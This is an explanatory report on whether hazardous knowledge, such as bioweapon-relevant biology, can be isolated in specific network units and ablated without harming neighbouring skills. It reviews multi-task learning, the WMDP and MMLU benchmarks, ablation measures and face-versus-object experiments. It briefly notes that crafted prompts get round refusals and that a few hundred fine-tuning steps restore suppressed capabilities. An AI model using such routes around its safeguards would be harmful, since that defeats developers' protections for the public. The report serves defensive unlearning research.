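# Can a hazardous capability be isolated in task-specific units and removed without harming related skills?

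## What would it mean to isolate a capability in a network?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and in doing so it picks up much of what the text contains. Its training data includes biology textbooks, virology papers and histories of weapons programmes, so it can explain cell division to a student, but it may also have knowledge that would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Its developer would like to remove that hazardous knowledge without making the model worse at teaching biology.

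*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or obtain such weapons. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests. But refusal leaves the knowledge in the model, and attackers can get round the refusal with specially built prompts, as *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) points out. If the developer had deleted the knowledge, those prompts could not extract it.

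One way to delete weapons knowledge from a network would be to find the parts that serve only that knowledge, switch them off and release the rest. Whether such parts exist depends on how training spreads many tasks over one set of parameters. Multi-task learning researchers have studied this question since the 1990s, mostly without considering weapons.

### Units, layers and losses

A neural network consists of small computing elements, or units, in successive layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the weights), adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. For a unit $j$ with inputs $x_i$ this gives the output

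$$h_j=\phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}x_i\Big).$$

Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. A layer's depth is its position between the network's input and output. Layers near the input are called early, and those near the output are called late or deep. In an image network, the first layer detects edges and simple shapes, which later layers combine into complex features, as Scholte, Losch and colleagues (2017) explain in *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions*.

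A unit is the smallest part of the network that researchers switch off. Depending on the study, it may be a single neuron, a convolutional filter (a small pattern detector applied at every position in an image), an attention head (a component that carries information between words) or an expert (a small sub-network that handles only some of the words).

Training measures a network's error with the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the desired ones. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight were increased. Training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The role a unit ends up with comes from the gradients that reached it, since nobody assigns it one.

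### Several tasks on one set of layers

In multi-task learning, a single network learns several tasks at once. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, used a design in which one hidden layer feeds a separate output for each task. One of these networks took in a 32-pixel strip of a simulated road image, passed it through 16 hidden units and produced nine outputs. The main output was the steering direction, and the other eight were quantities such as the position of the road's left edge and the brightness of its surface. Steering error was about 16% lower than in the best network that learned steering alone. When Caruana shuffled the extra tasks' training signals among the examples, in this problem and two others, the advantage disappeared, so the benefit came from information that the tasks had in common.

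In hard parameter sharing, all tasks use the same hidden layers, and only the output layers, or heads, are separate. *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Ruder, 2017) contrasts this with soft parameter sharing, in which each task has its own model and a penalty on the distance between the models' parameters keeps them similar.

Hard sharing has a compact mathematical form. Let $\theta_{sh}$ stand for the shared parameters, $\theta_i$ for the head of task $i$, and $\ell_i$ for that task's loss. In the notation of *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (2024), training minimises a weighted sum over the $m$ tasks,

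$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i\,\ell_i(\theta_{sh},\theta_i),$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ are non-negative and add up to one. Differentiating this sum shows where each parameter's gradient comes from:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}=\alpha_i\frac{\partial\ell_i}{\partial\theta_i},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_{sh}}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i\frac{\partial\ell_i}{\partial\theta_{sh}}.$$

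Only task $i$ affects the training of its head, which appears in one term of the loss, but every task affects the shared parameters, which appear in all the terms. Suppose two tasks count equally, and their gradients for some shared weight are +0.4 and −0.2. The average gradient is +0.1, so training lowers the weight, which helps the task with the larger gradient and slightly hurts the other.

Joint training can therefore do harm, which is called negative transfer. In *Identifying beneficial task relations for multi-task learning in deep neural networks*, Bingel and Søgaard (2017) tested all 90 ordered pairs of ten language tasks and found that adding the second task improved performance on the first in only 40. Each training step used one randomly chosen task, so the two tasks' gradients were never added together in a single step, but both tasks still changed the shared layers.

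Caruana noted that, even with hard sharing, some hidden units can specialise in one task or a few, while the other tasks keep their connections to those units weak. In a network with one hidden layer, the output for task $k$ is $y_k=\sum_j v_{kj}h_j$. If $v_{kj}$ is zero, deleting unit $j$ does not change the output for task $k$, and task $k$ sends no gradient back through that unit. A unit in the shared layer can therefore be task-specific, meaning that removing it harms one task much more than the others.

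The connection $v_{kj}$ may not stay at zero, though, because it has its own gradient, equal to $h_j$ times the derivative of task $k$'s loss with respect to that task's output. Whenever the unit's activity correlates with the remaining error on task $k$, training moves $v_{kj}$ away from zero and task $k$ begins to use the unit. Caruana called this eavesdropping, where a feature that develops for one task becomes available to another that would have struggled to learn it. This improves accuracy but makes the feature harder to delete later without harming task $k$, and it is most likely to happen when two tasks need the same features.

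Tasks are related when they need many of the same features, but there is no agreed way to measure relatedness. Caruana built artificial functions and counted the variables that pairs of them shared. Scholte and colleagues chose their task pairs by judgement and said that defining relatedness was an open problem. Any report of a result about "related" tasks therefore has to state the definition used.

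### The language model as an extreme case

A language model has no separate heads. It learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is the average error of those predictions. Suppose an analyst sorts the training tokens by the skill that each one exercises, such as translation, algebra or virology. The same average then becomes

$$L(\theta)=\sum_k \alpha_k\,\ell_k(\theta),$$

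with $\alpha_k$ the fraction of tokens that belong to skill $k$. This is the joint loss again with the $\theta_i$ gone. There may be thousands of tasks, depending on how finely the analyst sorts, and they have one trunk and one output layer between them. *One Model, Many Skills* (2026), a study of code analysis, likewise treats the large language model as a natural setting for hard sharing, since its capacity can accommodate many tasks in a single set of weights.

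The comparison is limited because the designer of Caruana's network listed the tasks beforehand, while a language model's tasks are defined by the analyst. Nothing in training marks the boundary between virology and weapons knowledge. A language model also has a single output layer, so there is no "weapons head" to remove. Any separation between skills has to arise inside the trunk, and the single output layer may limit how separate they can become.

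### What unlearning has to lose and what it has to keep

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen capability but keeps the rest. A hazardous capability is knowledge or skill that a developer wants the model to lack because it could be misused. A neighbouring skill is a benign one that draws on much of the same knowledge. For example, introductory virology overlaps with the knowledge used to make biological weapons, and computer security overlaps with hacking.

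Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three grades. Green covers general biology, and red covers directly dangerous material such as instructions for producing smallpox. Yellow falls in between and includes expert-level virology and reverse genetics (reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence). They aim to remove red knowledge by deleting yellow, while keeping as much green as possible. They accept that this will remove some legitimate science.

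Two collections of text turn these aims into something a computer can optimise. The forget set stands for what the model should lose, the retain set for what it should keep, and a typical method minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

This is itself a two-task problem over shared weights, so the two tasks can conflict. For biology, Li and colleagues took their forget set from research papers in PubMed. They also gathered a retain set of ordinary biology, but used general Wikipedia text instead. It worked better with their method, because a retain set too close to the forget set risked restoring the deleted knowledge.

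Hazardous material is hard to separate from related material even in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered that data instead of altering a finished model, used keywords from the biology forget set to flag 9.36% of the documents in their last phase of training. A classifier trained on expert-labelled examples then cleared nearly half of those.

A model that no longer answers questions about a hazardous subject may still have the knowledge. A little further training restores a suppressed capability, whereas the model would have to relearn one that had been removed. This difference matters a great deal for models whose weights anyone can download. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards of this kind with at most several hundred steps of further training.

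One of several ways to make a network unlearn a capability is to delete the parts that store it. This relies on localisation, which means finding a limited set of parameters that stores the capability, or forcing the network to store it in one. The deletion is called ablation. The researcher switches a unit off, usually by setting its output to zero, and observes which abilities suffer.

### Two tests, WMDP and MMLU

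Most of the removal experiments depend on the same pair of multiple-choice tests. Both offer four options per question, so blind guessing scores 25%.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) measures hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues first released it with 4,157 questions, but the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668, of which 1,273 concern biology. A public test of dangerous knowledge would be dangerous, so the questions cover its precursors, its components and closely related knowledge. To check whether the public questions were a good substitute, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, before and after unlearning.

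A low WMDP score is more informative than a high one. A model that fails the test probably lacks knowledge an attacker would need, while a model that passes may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reaches a similar view, and adds that the questions resemble a textbook quiz and that leading models had largely saturated the test. A low score is harder to interpret if the model was trained to produce it, because suppressed knowledge and removed knowledge can look the same on a multiple-choice test.

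The multiple-choice format also makes some answers guessable. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, so a model could lose every relevant fact and still score far above the 25% expected from random guessing. They therefore built a stricter version of 868 questions by dropping those that three other models could answer from the options alone.

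The second test, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), is a proxy for everything the model should keep. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from law to college chemistry, and they estimated that experts would answer about 90% correctly. In every subject, the model answers by assigning a probability to each of the letters A to D.

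MMLU's average score is a poor measure of whether unlearning has harmed related skills. College biology accounts for 144 of the 14,079 test questions, according to *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024). If unlearning cut accuracy in that subject by 40 percentage points and changed nothing else, the average would drop by about 0.4 points, which a reader would take for noise. Harm to related skills has to be judged from the subject scores, which are imprecise. With 144 questions, sampling error alone is about four points either way, although comparing answers to the same questions before and after unlearning reduces it.

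O'Brien and colleagues accordingly split the test into two scores, one for 53 subjects outside biology and one for high-school and college biology. They leave virology out of both because it overlaps too much with WMDP. That is reasonable, but it means the scores don't show what happens to one of the subjects closest to the hazard.

### The hypothesis

The case for deleting late units starts from a conjecture by Scholte and colleagues about the human visual system. They reasoned that early features such as edges are useful for almost any task, while late features depend on the required output. Two unrelated tasks should therefore share early layers but use different late ones. In their image network, sharing did fall with depth when the tasks were unrelated. Applying this idea to unlearning is an extrapolation, since their paper does not address dangerous knowledge. If tasks do separate in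 late layers, deleting the right late units should remove one task and spare related ones.

Let $D_k(U)$ be the rise in loss on task $k$ when a researcher ablates a set of units $U$. The hypothesis is that the late layers of a network contain a set $U$ for which $D_k(U)$ is large enough on the hazardous capability to reduce performance on a sound test of it to chance, and close to zero on every neighbouring skill.

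Isolating a hazardous capability requires units that matter only to that task and carry enough of the capability that the remaining units cannot supply it without them. There must also be a reliable way to find these units. High activity on virology papers is weak evidence that a unit is one of them, since a unit can respond strongly to a text and contribute little to the answer. Neighbouring skills must not use the same units either. Preserving law or history would not show this, because those subjects share little with the hazardous capability, whereas ordinary virology shares a good deal. The skills a developer most wants to protect are thus related tasks, but experiments have shown late separation mainly for unrelated ones.

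## How is a unit's contribution to each task measured?

The hypothesis depends on $D_k(U)$, the rise in loss on task $k$ when a researcher ablates the units $U$. Measuring it for one unit means running the network without that unit, but the next layer of an ordinary network needs a number from every unit, and any number, even zero, carries information. Scholte and colleagues point out that retraining the network without the unit would solve this problem, but is impractical for thousands of units. Researchers therefore replace the unit's output with another value, or leave the network intact and estimate the unit's role from its activity.

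### Replacing a unit with noise

Scholte and colleagues replace a unit's parameters with random values and average over the results, which statisticians call marginalisation. Let $\theta$ be the weights and bias of one unit, with learned values $\hat\theta$, and let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the intact network assigns to class $y$ for image $x$. They draw new parameters from a normal distribution centred on the learned values, with variance 1, and average the predicted probabilities over $S=100$ draws:

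$$p_{\setminus\theta}(y\mid x)\approx\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p\big(y\mid x,\theta^{(s)}\big),\qquad \theta^{(s)}\sim\mathcal N(\hat\theta, I).$$

They compare this average with the intact network's probability on a logarithmic scale of odds:

$$WE_\theta(y\mid x)=\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{1-p(y\mid x)}-\log_2\frac{p_{\setminus\theta}(y\mid x)}{1-p_{\setminus\theta}(y\mid x)}.$$

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the odds fall from 4 to 1 and $WE_\theta$ is 2. A negative value means that the unit was evidence against the class. The last step turns these values into a contribution to a task $t$ with $K$ classes. Scholte and colleagues average the absolute values over more than 500 test images, using only correct predictions, and then average over the classes:

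$$C_\theta(y)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big|WE_\theta(y\mid x_j)\big|,\qquad TC_\theta(t)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}C_\theta(y_k).$$

Each unit has one number per task. Two similar, large numbers indicate a shared unit, and one large and one small number indicate a task-specific one.

The noise may be a poor substitute for removing a filter, because its standard deviation is 1 whatever the size of the weights. If a filter's weights are around 0.05, the noise is twenty times larger, so the filter may produce huge outputs and disrupt performance on a task that hardly depended on it. If the weights are around 5, the draws stay close to the learned values and the filter keeps working. The derivation also assumes that the parameters are independent, although training adjusts them together.

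The logarithmic scale exaggerates changes near certainty. A fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.99 scores 3.3 but hardly affects the network's accuracy, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 scores 0.6 but may change its answer. Because the measure takes absolute values, a unit that lowers the probability of the right class can score as high as one that raises it. Averaging over classes can also skew the comparison between tasks. One of Scholte and colleagues' networks learned 234 object categories and 15 text labels, so a unit essential to a single category would have its score divided by 234, while a unit essential to a single label would have its score divided by 15.

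### Switching units off

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained networks to recognise both faces and objects, and used ablation to measure how much the two tasks share filters. Within a layer, they set each filter's output to zero, one at a time, and ranked the filters separately for each task by how much the loss rose. They then switched off the top 20% of filters in each ranking together, one ranking at a time, and compared the damage to the two tasks. The selection is greedy, meaning it takes the filters with the highest individual scores without searching for the most damaging combination.

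Let $d_1$ be the proportional drop in performance on the target task, whose top filters the researcher has removed, and $d_2$ the proportional drop on the other task. The selectivity of the damage is

$$s=\frac{d_1-d_2}{d_1+d_2}.$$

Suppose a network scores 80% on faces and 60% on objects. Removing the top face filters lowers the face score to 40% and the object score to 54%. The proportional drops are $d_1=0.5$ on the intended task and $d_2=0.1$ on the other, so $s=(d_1-d_2)/(d_1+d_2)=0.67$. If the top object filters are removed instead, the object score falls to 24% and the face score to 64%, so $d_1=0.6$, $d_2=0.2$ and $s=0.5$. The segregation index is the average of the two values of $s$, here 0.58. It is 0 when removal harms both tasks equally and 1 when all the harm falls on the intended task.

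A developer who wants to delete a capability needs to know how much harm spills over. Rearranging the definition of $s$ gives $d_2(1+s)=d_1(1-s)$, and therefore a collateral ratio of

$$\frac{d_2}{d_1}=\frac{1-s}{1+s}.$$

At an index of 1/3, an ablation harms the other task half as much as the target task, so if it lowers performance on the target task by 40%, it lowers performance on the other task by 20%. At 0.75, it harms the other task one seventh as much. An ablation can therefore noticeably damage the other task even when the index looks high.

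Converting the index into a ratio is exact only if both directions have the same selectivity. In the example above, an index of 0.58 gives a ratio of 0.26, while the real ratios are 0.20 for faces and 0.33 for objects. The gap can be wider when the selectivities differ more. Selectivities of 1 and 0.5 average to 0.75, which gives a ratio of one seventh, but if the 0.5 belongs to the hazardous capability, deleting its units harms the neighbouring skill a third as much as the hazardous capability. A developer removing that capability doesn't need the score for the other direction, so the score for the hazardous direction should be reported separately.

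The index also doesn't measure the size of the damage. Drops of 4% and 1% give $s=0.6$, and so do drops of 80% and 20%, although only the second ablation comes close to removing a capability. When both drops are tiny, sampling error can give the score almost any value. If the other task improves after the ablation, $d_2$ is negative and $s$ can exceed 1.

Guessing also distorts the proportional drop. A model that falls from 60% to 25%, the chance level on a four-option test, has lost everything the test measures, but its proportional drop is only 0.58. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, rescale their accuracy-based scores so that chance counts as zero. They then subtract one task's score from the other's without dividing by the total, so drops of 4% and 1% would give 0.03, while drops of 80% and 20% would give 0.6.

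Two tasks may be separable even when the segregation index is low, because the ranking measures only the harm to the target task. For example, if removing filter A lowers face performance by 10 points and object performance by 9, while removing filter B lowers face performance by 8 and leaves object performance unchanged, A ranks first for faces. Yet deleting A gives a selectivity of about 0.05, while deleting B would give 1. A search that penalised harm to the other task might therefore find a better set than the top 20%. The 20% cutoff is also a choice. If fewer filters than that serve mainly faces, the group will include shared filters, and deleting it will do more harm to object performance.

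The damage from ablating a unit also depends on the value that replaces its output, so it is hard to compare between studies that use different replacements. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated filters in image networks by fixing their outputs either at zero or at their average values. Fixing them at the average did significantly more damage, which is surprising because an average value is closer to what later layers normally receive.

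Neuroscientists call it a double dissociation when removing one set of units mainly harms task 1 and removing another set mainly harms task 2. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial literature showing that double dissociations can arise in distributed networks without separable parts. Neuroscientists have nonetheless often read them as evidence of separate modules. Béna and Goodman also warn that single-lesion experiments can mislead, even when they produce a double dissociation. A positive segregation index is a double dissociation on average, so it shows that different units matter more to different tasks, but not that any unit serves only one task.

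### Measures that leave the network intact

Ablation is slow because each unit or group requires a separate run through the test data. Researchers can instead calculate several other measures from a network's normal activity or gradients.

Response selectivity measures how much more strongly a unit responds to one kind of input than to others. For classes of image, Morcos and colleagues use

$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}},$$

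where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. The formula has the same shape as the one for $s$, but it has activity where $s$ has damage, and the two can disagree completely.

Similarity measures compare whole layers. In *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020) average a layer's activity over all the examples of a task and correlate the averages for two tasks. They tested this on a simulated drone that had to locate and identify objects. When they varied the share of hidden units that the tasks had in common, the correlation rose with the overlap. Even with no overlap, the network made errors when it performed two tasks at once, so shared hidden units could not explain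 all the interference.

The measure worked because Ravi and colleagues' network receives a signal that identifies the current task and opens some units while closing others. In a network with a plain shared trunk, an image produces the same hidden activity whichever output the researcher reads, so the correlation between tasks on identical images is 1 even if the two heads use entirely different units. Language-model tasks have the opposite problem because they usually come with different texts. Activity on virology and law may differ because the words differ, even if the answers depend on the same units.

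A third approach is probing, in which a researcher freezes the network and trains a second, small network to extract information from part of it. Béna and Goodman built networks from two connected modules and showed them pairs of handwritten digits. They probed each module for each digit, ablated each module, and correlated each module's activity across images that shared a digit. The three measures showed similar trends, which is somewhat reassuring, but these were toy networks whose module boundaries were set in advance. A successful probe shows only that a module contains the information, not that the rest of the network uses it.

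Gradient attribution comes closer to ablation. For a small change in a unit's output $h_j$, the gradient gives the change in a task's loss. Extending that straight line all the way to zero gives an estimate of the damage from ablation:

$$\ell_k(h_j=0)-\ell_k(h_j)\approx -h_j\,\frac{\partial\ell_k}{\partial h_j}.$$

One backward pass gives this estimate for every unit, so the method suits very large networks. It fails where the loss curve is far from straight. Suppose the probability of the right answer is $1/(1+e^{-h})$, the loss is its negative logarithm, and one unit supplies $h=10$. The probability is then close to 1, so the curve is nearly flat and the estimate is 0.0005. Setting the unit to zero cuts the probability to one half and raises the loss by 0.69, more than a thousand times the estimate.

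### Selectivity without necessity

A unit can respond strongly to a task's inputs without being needed for the task. Response selectivity depends only on the unit's output $h_j$, while the harm from ablation also depends on its connection $v_{kj}$ to task $k$ and on whether other units can supply the same information. A unit may be highly active on every face image and still have a near-zero connection to the task, or carry the same information as nine other units. Conversely, an edge detector that is equally active for every class has near-zero selectivity, but many later features may depend on it.

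Morcos and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each unit's selectivity and the rise in loss after ablating it. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when ablated. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so ablating more selective filters tended to raise the loss less. This negative correlation came mostly from early layers and was absent in later ones.

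In the same study, units in later layers were more selective, but ablation gave no sign that they were more important. A researcher who recorded only responses might choose late units for deletion because they look more specialised. These experiments concern classes within one task, so they don't directly show how task-specific units behave. Dobs and colleagues give more direct evidence from a network with two tasks. They remark that response selectivity ranked their filters less well than the rise in loss did.

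Ablation cannot show whether a network needed to develop selective units in the first place, since it removes a unit from a network that has already trained with it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. They added the network's average selectivity $\mu_{SI}$ to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{classification}}-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selective units and a positive one rewards them. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. In another network, trained on a harder set of photographs, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. A further test showed that training with the penalty had suppressed selectivity more generally,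 rather than merely moving it from single units to combinations of units.

So a network can recognise cats well without having cat units. Meta AI's (2020) plain-language account of these experiments compares selectivity to a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but does not propel it. This comparison may understate the role of selectivity in networks trained in the usual way. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that class selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the data. Some selective units in a finished network could be left over from this early stage, when the network needed them.

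Leavitt and Morcos also review an earlier experiment in which ablating class-selective units lowered accuracy on particular classes, though not always the ones those units responded to. Accuracy on other classes often rose enough to leave the overall score unchanged. After unlearning, gains in some skills could likewise hide losses in others on a broad benchmark, which is another reason to check skills separately.

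### Redundancy

Scholte and colleagues found that most units in the last hidden layers appeared to contribute little to either task. They attribute this to the large number of units and to their use of dropout, a training technique that switches off a random fraction of units at each step so that units depend less on one another and the network cannot rely on any one of them. The layers did contribute to both tasks, since all the information for both outputs passed through them. Their units looked unimportant because the method disturbed only one at a time.

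Morcos and colleagues argue that dropout encourages a network to copy information across units, but only enough to withstand losing the fraction dropped in training. They trained small networks with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout and then ablated units in random order. Accuracy hardly fell until the ablated fraction exceeded the fraction dropped in training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on real labels. Removing a random 20% of units from a layer trained with 30% dropout may therefore barely reduce accuracy, even when the layer is essential.

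*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* illustrates redundancy with an orchestra. If one string player leaves, the others usually cover the part, but losing the whole string section would ruin the performance. Measuring each player's contribution separately does not reveal the section's importance, even if the results are added up.

For example, suppose two networks each score 90% on a skill when intact and would score 50% by guessing, so ablation can lower the score by at most 40 points. In the first network, units A and B are copies and either is enough for the skill, while the second network needs both.

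| | A and B are copies | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from removing A | 0 | 40 |
| Damage from removing B | 0 | 40 |
| Sum of the single scores | 0 | 80 |
| Damage from removing both | 40 | 40 |

The single scores miss the whole effect in the first network and count it twice in the second. Greedy ranking is also unreliable, because both copies in the first network score zero and rank last, so a researcher who deletes the top 20% leaves them in place. If the deletion then has little effect on the hazardous capability, the reason may be only that the ranking missed the backup copies.

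One remedy is to ablate many groups of units and calculate each unit's share of the damage. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* describes a method that treats the parts of a system as players in a game, and each set of undamaged parts as a coalition. A part's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when the parts join the coalition one at a time, over every possible order. In the first network, A adds 40 points if it joins before B and nothing if it joins after, so its value is 20. In the second network, A adds nothing if it joins before B and 40 points if it joins after, so its value is again 20.

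The number of measurements needed grows quickly, because $n$ units have $2^n$ possible coalitions. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, could lesion a network exhaustively because it was small and played a simple arcade game. A researcher can only sample the coalitions in a layer of 512 filters. Shapley values add up to the total, but they don't predict what a particular deletion will do. A has a value of 20 in both networks, yet deleting A alone leaves the skill intact in the first and destroys it in the second.

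## Do related and unrelated tasks share units at the same depths?

Most of the direct evidence comes from two experiments with image networks. Scholte and colleagues trained one network on two related tasks and another on two unrelated ones, then compared how much the tasks shared units in each network. Dobs and colleagues trained a single network on faces and objects and used ablation to measure how much the two tasks relied on separate units at each layer. Both groups wanted to explain why the human visual system has specialised pathways and regions.

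### Object classes and text labels

Scholte and colleagues used AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. They split the last layer, which gives the output, into two heads. They trained two copies of the network on the same set of about half a million photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The photographs covered 234 fine classes, grouped into 15 coarse ones. Each photograph had one of 15 short text labels pasted over it in a random size, colour and position.

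One network learned the fine and the coarse class of each photograph. Scholte and colleagues considered these tasks related because coarse recognition depends heavily on the features formed for fine recognition. The other network learned the fine class and the text label, which they considered mostly independent. Both networks saw the same images, including the text, so the images cannot explain a difference in the networks' internal organisation. In each network, one task had 234 classes and the other had 15, so any bias from averaging over unequal numbers of classes should be similar in both.

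| Top-5 error | Fine object classes | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 97.9% | 66.7% |
| Related network (second task: coarse classes) | 14.0% | 2.9% |
| Unrelated network (second task: text labels) | 15.2% | 4.9% |

The top-5 error is the share of 11,800 validation photographs for which the right answer was not among the network's five best guesses. Both networks learned both tasks, so a unit's small contribution to a task does not mean the network failed to learn it. The last two figures in the right-hand column are for different tasks, so they can't be compared. On the fine classes, the related network's error was 1.2 points lower, as one would expect if coarse labels help a network learn fine ones and text labels do not. That gap is larger than the sampling error for a test this size, but Scholte and colleagues trained only one network per condition, and two networks trained the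 same way might differ by as much.

They then used the noise method to calculate how much each unit contributed to the fine-class task and to the second task. In layers 2 to 5, units contributed to the two tasks much more equally in the related network than in the unrelated one. Sharing stayed high throughout the related network but fell towards the later layers of the unrelated one.

Scholte and colleagues did not calculate a score for the sharing in each layer, so readers have to judge this trend by eye. The figure supports a difference between the two networks, but readers can't tell from it how steeply sharing fell or whether a second pair of networks would show the same pattern.

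Scholte and colleagues predicted that sharing in the unrelated network would be highest in the first layer, but it was lower there than they expected. They suggest that reading text needs little besides horizontal and vertical lines, so the other first-layer filters serve only object recognition. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and it weakens the general premise that tasks share early features.

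The fully connected layers are uninformative for a different reason. Most of their units were near-black in both networks because of redundancy, so the fall in sharing is evidence only about the convolutional layers. The method was least able to detect separation in the last layers, which is where the conjecture predicts it should be cleanest.

Even the network trained on unrelated tasks had some units at every layer that contributed to both tasks. Scholte and colleagues compare these units with the cross-talk between pathways in the brain. A developer who removed them to eliminate one task would also harm the other, even in this most favourable case.

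The related pair is also a special case because its labels are nested. Once a network has identified a beagle, it needs nothing more from the photograph to label it a dog. Few pairs of real skills are related so closely. Someone working on a biological weapon would need a good deal of virology, but virology does not contain the answers to questions about weapons. Fine and coarse recognition also use the same parts of the photograph, while the text occupies its own pixels, so some of the separation in the unrelated network may arise because its two tasks use different parts of the image.

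One detail of the figure favours the hypothesis. Scholte and colleagues noticed that blue cells predominated, meaning units that contributed a lot to the fine classes and little to the second task. They attributed this to the larger number of units needed to tell more than 200 classes apart. A hazardous capability may similarly be a specialised skill that needs everything ordinary biology needs and something more. Units that supply only the extra part could in principle be deleted with little harm to the general skill. Scholte and colleagues did not delete any such group, so their experiment does not show whether this would work.

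### Faces and objects

Dobs and colleagues tested whether their two tasks were unrelated, in the sense that the features a network learns for one are of little use for the other. They trained one network on faces and another on objects, then measured how well each network's features worked for the other's task. They could decode the identity of a face with 82.2% accuracy from the face-trained network, but with only 29.3% from the object-trained one. For object categories, accuracy was 74.1% from the object-trained network and 17.3% from the face-trained one.

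They then trained a single network, a VGG16 with 13 convolutional layers, to recognise both 1,714 people and 423 categories of object. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, describe its output as one joint layer of 2,137 classes. The network therefore had no separate heads, and nothing in its design marked which classes were faces. In this respect it is closer to a language model than the two-headed AlexNet is, although each class still had its own output unit.

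The segregation index was small in the early layers. It exceeded 1/3 from the sixth convolutional layer onwards and reached 0.75 at the thirteenth, where ablating units for one task harmed the other task about one seventh as much. The tasks therefore began to separate before the middle of the convolutional layers and separated further in later ones, although the network was not explicitly trained to separate them.

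This agrees with Scholte and colleagues' result for the network they trained on unrelated tasks. The index improves on their result because it gives a number for every layer and is measured by removing filters in groups, so duplicate information within a group can't mask the effect of the removal. However, this new result still covers only one trained network and one pair of tasks.

A positive index could be an artefact of the method. Even if two tasks used every filter equally, some would appear to matter more for one task by chance, and ranking the filters would select those. Dobs and colleagues checked this by splitting classes at random into two tasks and training a network on both. The index was 0.01, so the ranking alone produces almost no apparent segregation.

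The random split also bears on related tasks, because similar classes end up on both sides of it. Both tasks therefore need the same kinds of features and do not need separate filters. At an index of 0.01, removing the filters that matter most to one task harms the other 98% as much. Scholte and colleagues showed high sharing in their related network with a coloured figure, and this control supports the same conclusion with a number, for tasks whose labels are not nested.

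The faces came from a collection called VGGFace2 and the objects from ImageNet, so the network may have learned to separate two styles of photograph. The random split cannot test this explanation, because its two tasks do not differ in style. Dobs and colleagues ran a further control with two datasets to address this, and they attribute the segregation to the demands of the tasks. The collections also overlap in content. Gupta and Dobs point out that faces appear in many of the object images, so the network must often have processed a face while its task was to name an object.

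When Dobs and colleagues replaced faces with food or cars, the network again developed partly separate filters, but the segregation was weaker, possibly because recognising food or cars uses more of the features used for objects in general. Separation would then be a matter of degree, with faces near one end and randomly divided classes at the other. Where a hazardous capability falls in that range depends on how many features it shares with related skills. Common sense is a poor guide to this, since cars might seem as distinct from other objects as faces are, yet the network separated them less.

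### Deleting the specialised filters and retraining

In *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, Miao and Dobs (2025) tested whether the same face-and-object network could work without its specialised filters. Ablating the top 20% of face filters in the last convolutional layer cut face accuracy from 92.54% to 30.45%. They report this loss as 59.8 points, although the two accuracies differ by 62.1. Ablating the top object filters cut object accuracy from 52.34% to 21.19%.

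These losses are severe, but the network keeps much of its ability to recognize faces. It still names 30% of people correctly, whereas guessing among 1,714 people would be right about 0.06% of the time. Reducing face recognition to chance, as the hypothesis requires of a hazardous capability, would mean removing more filters. The next filters in the ranking matter less to faces and may be more widely shared, so the harm to object recognition would probably grow faster than the index of 0.75 implies.

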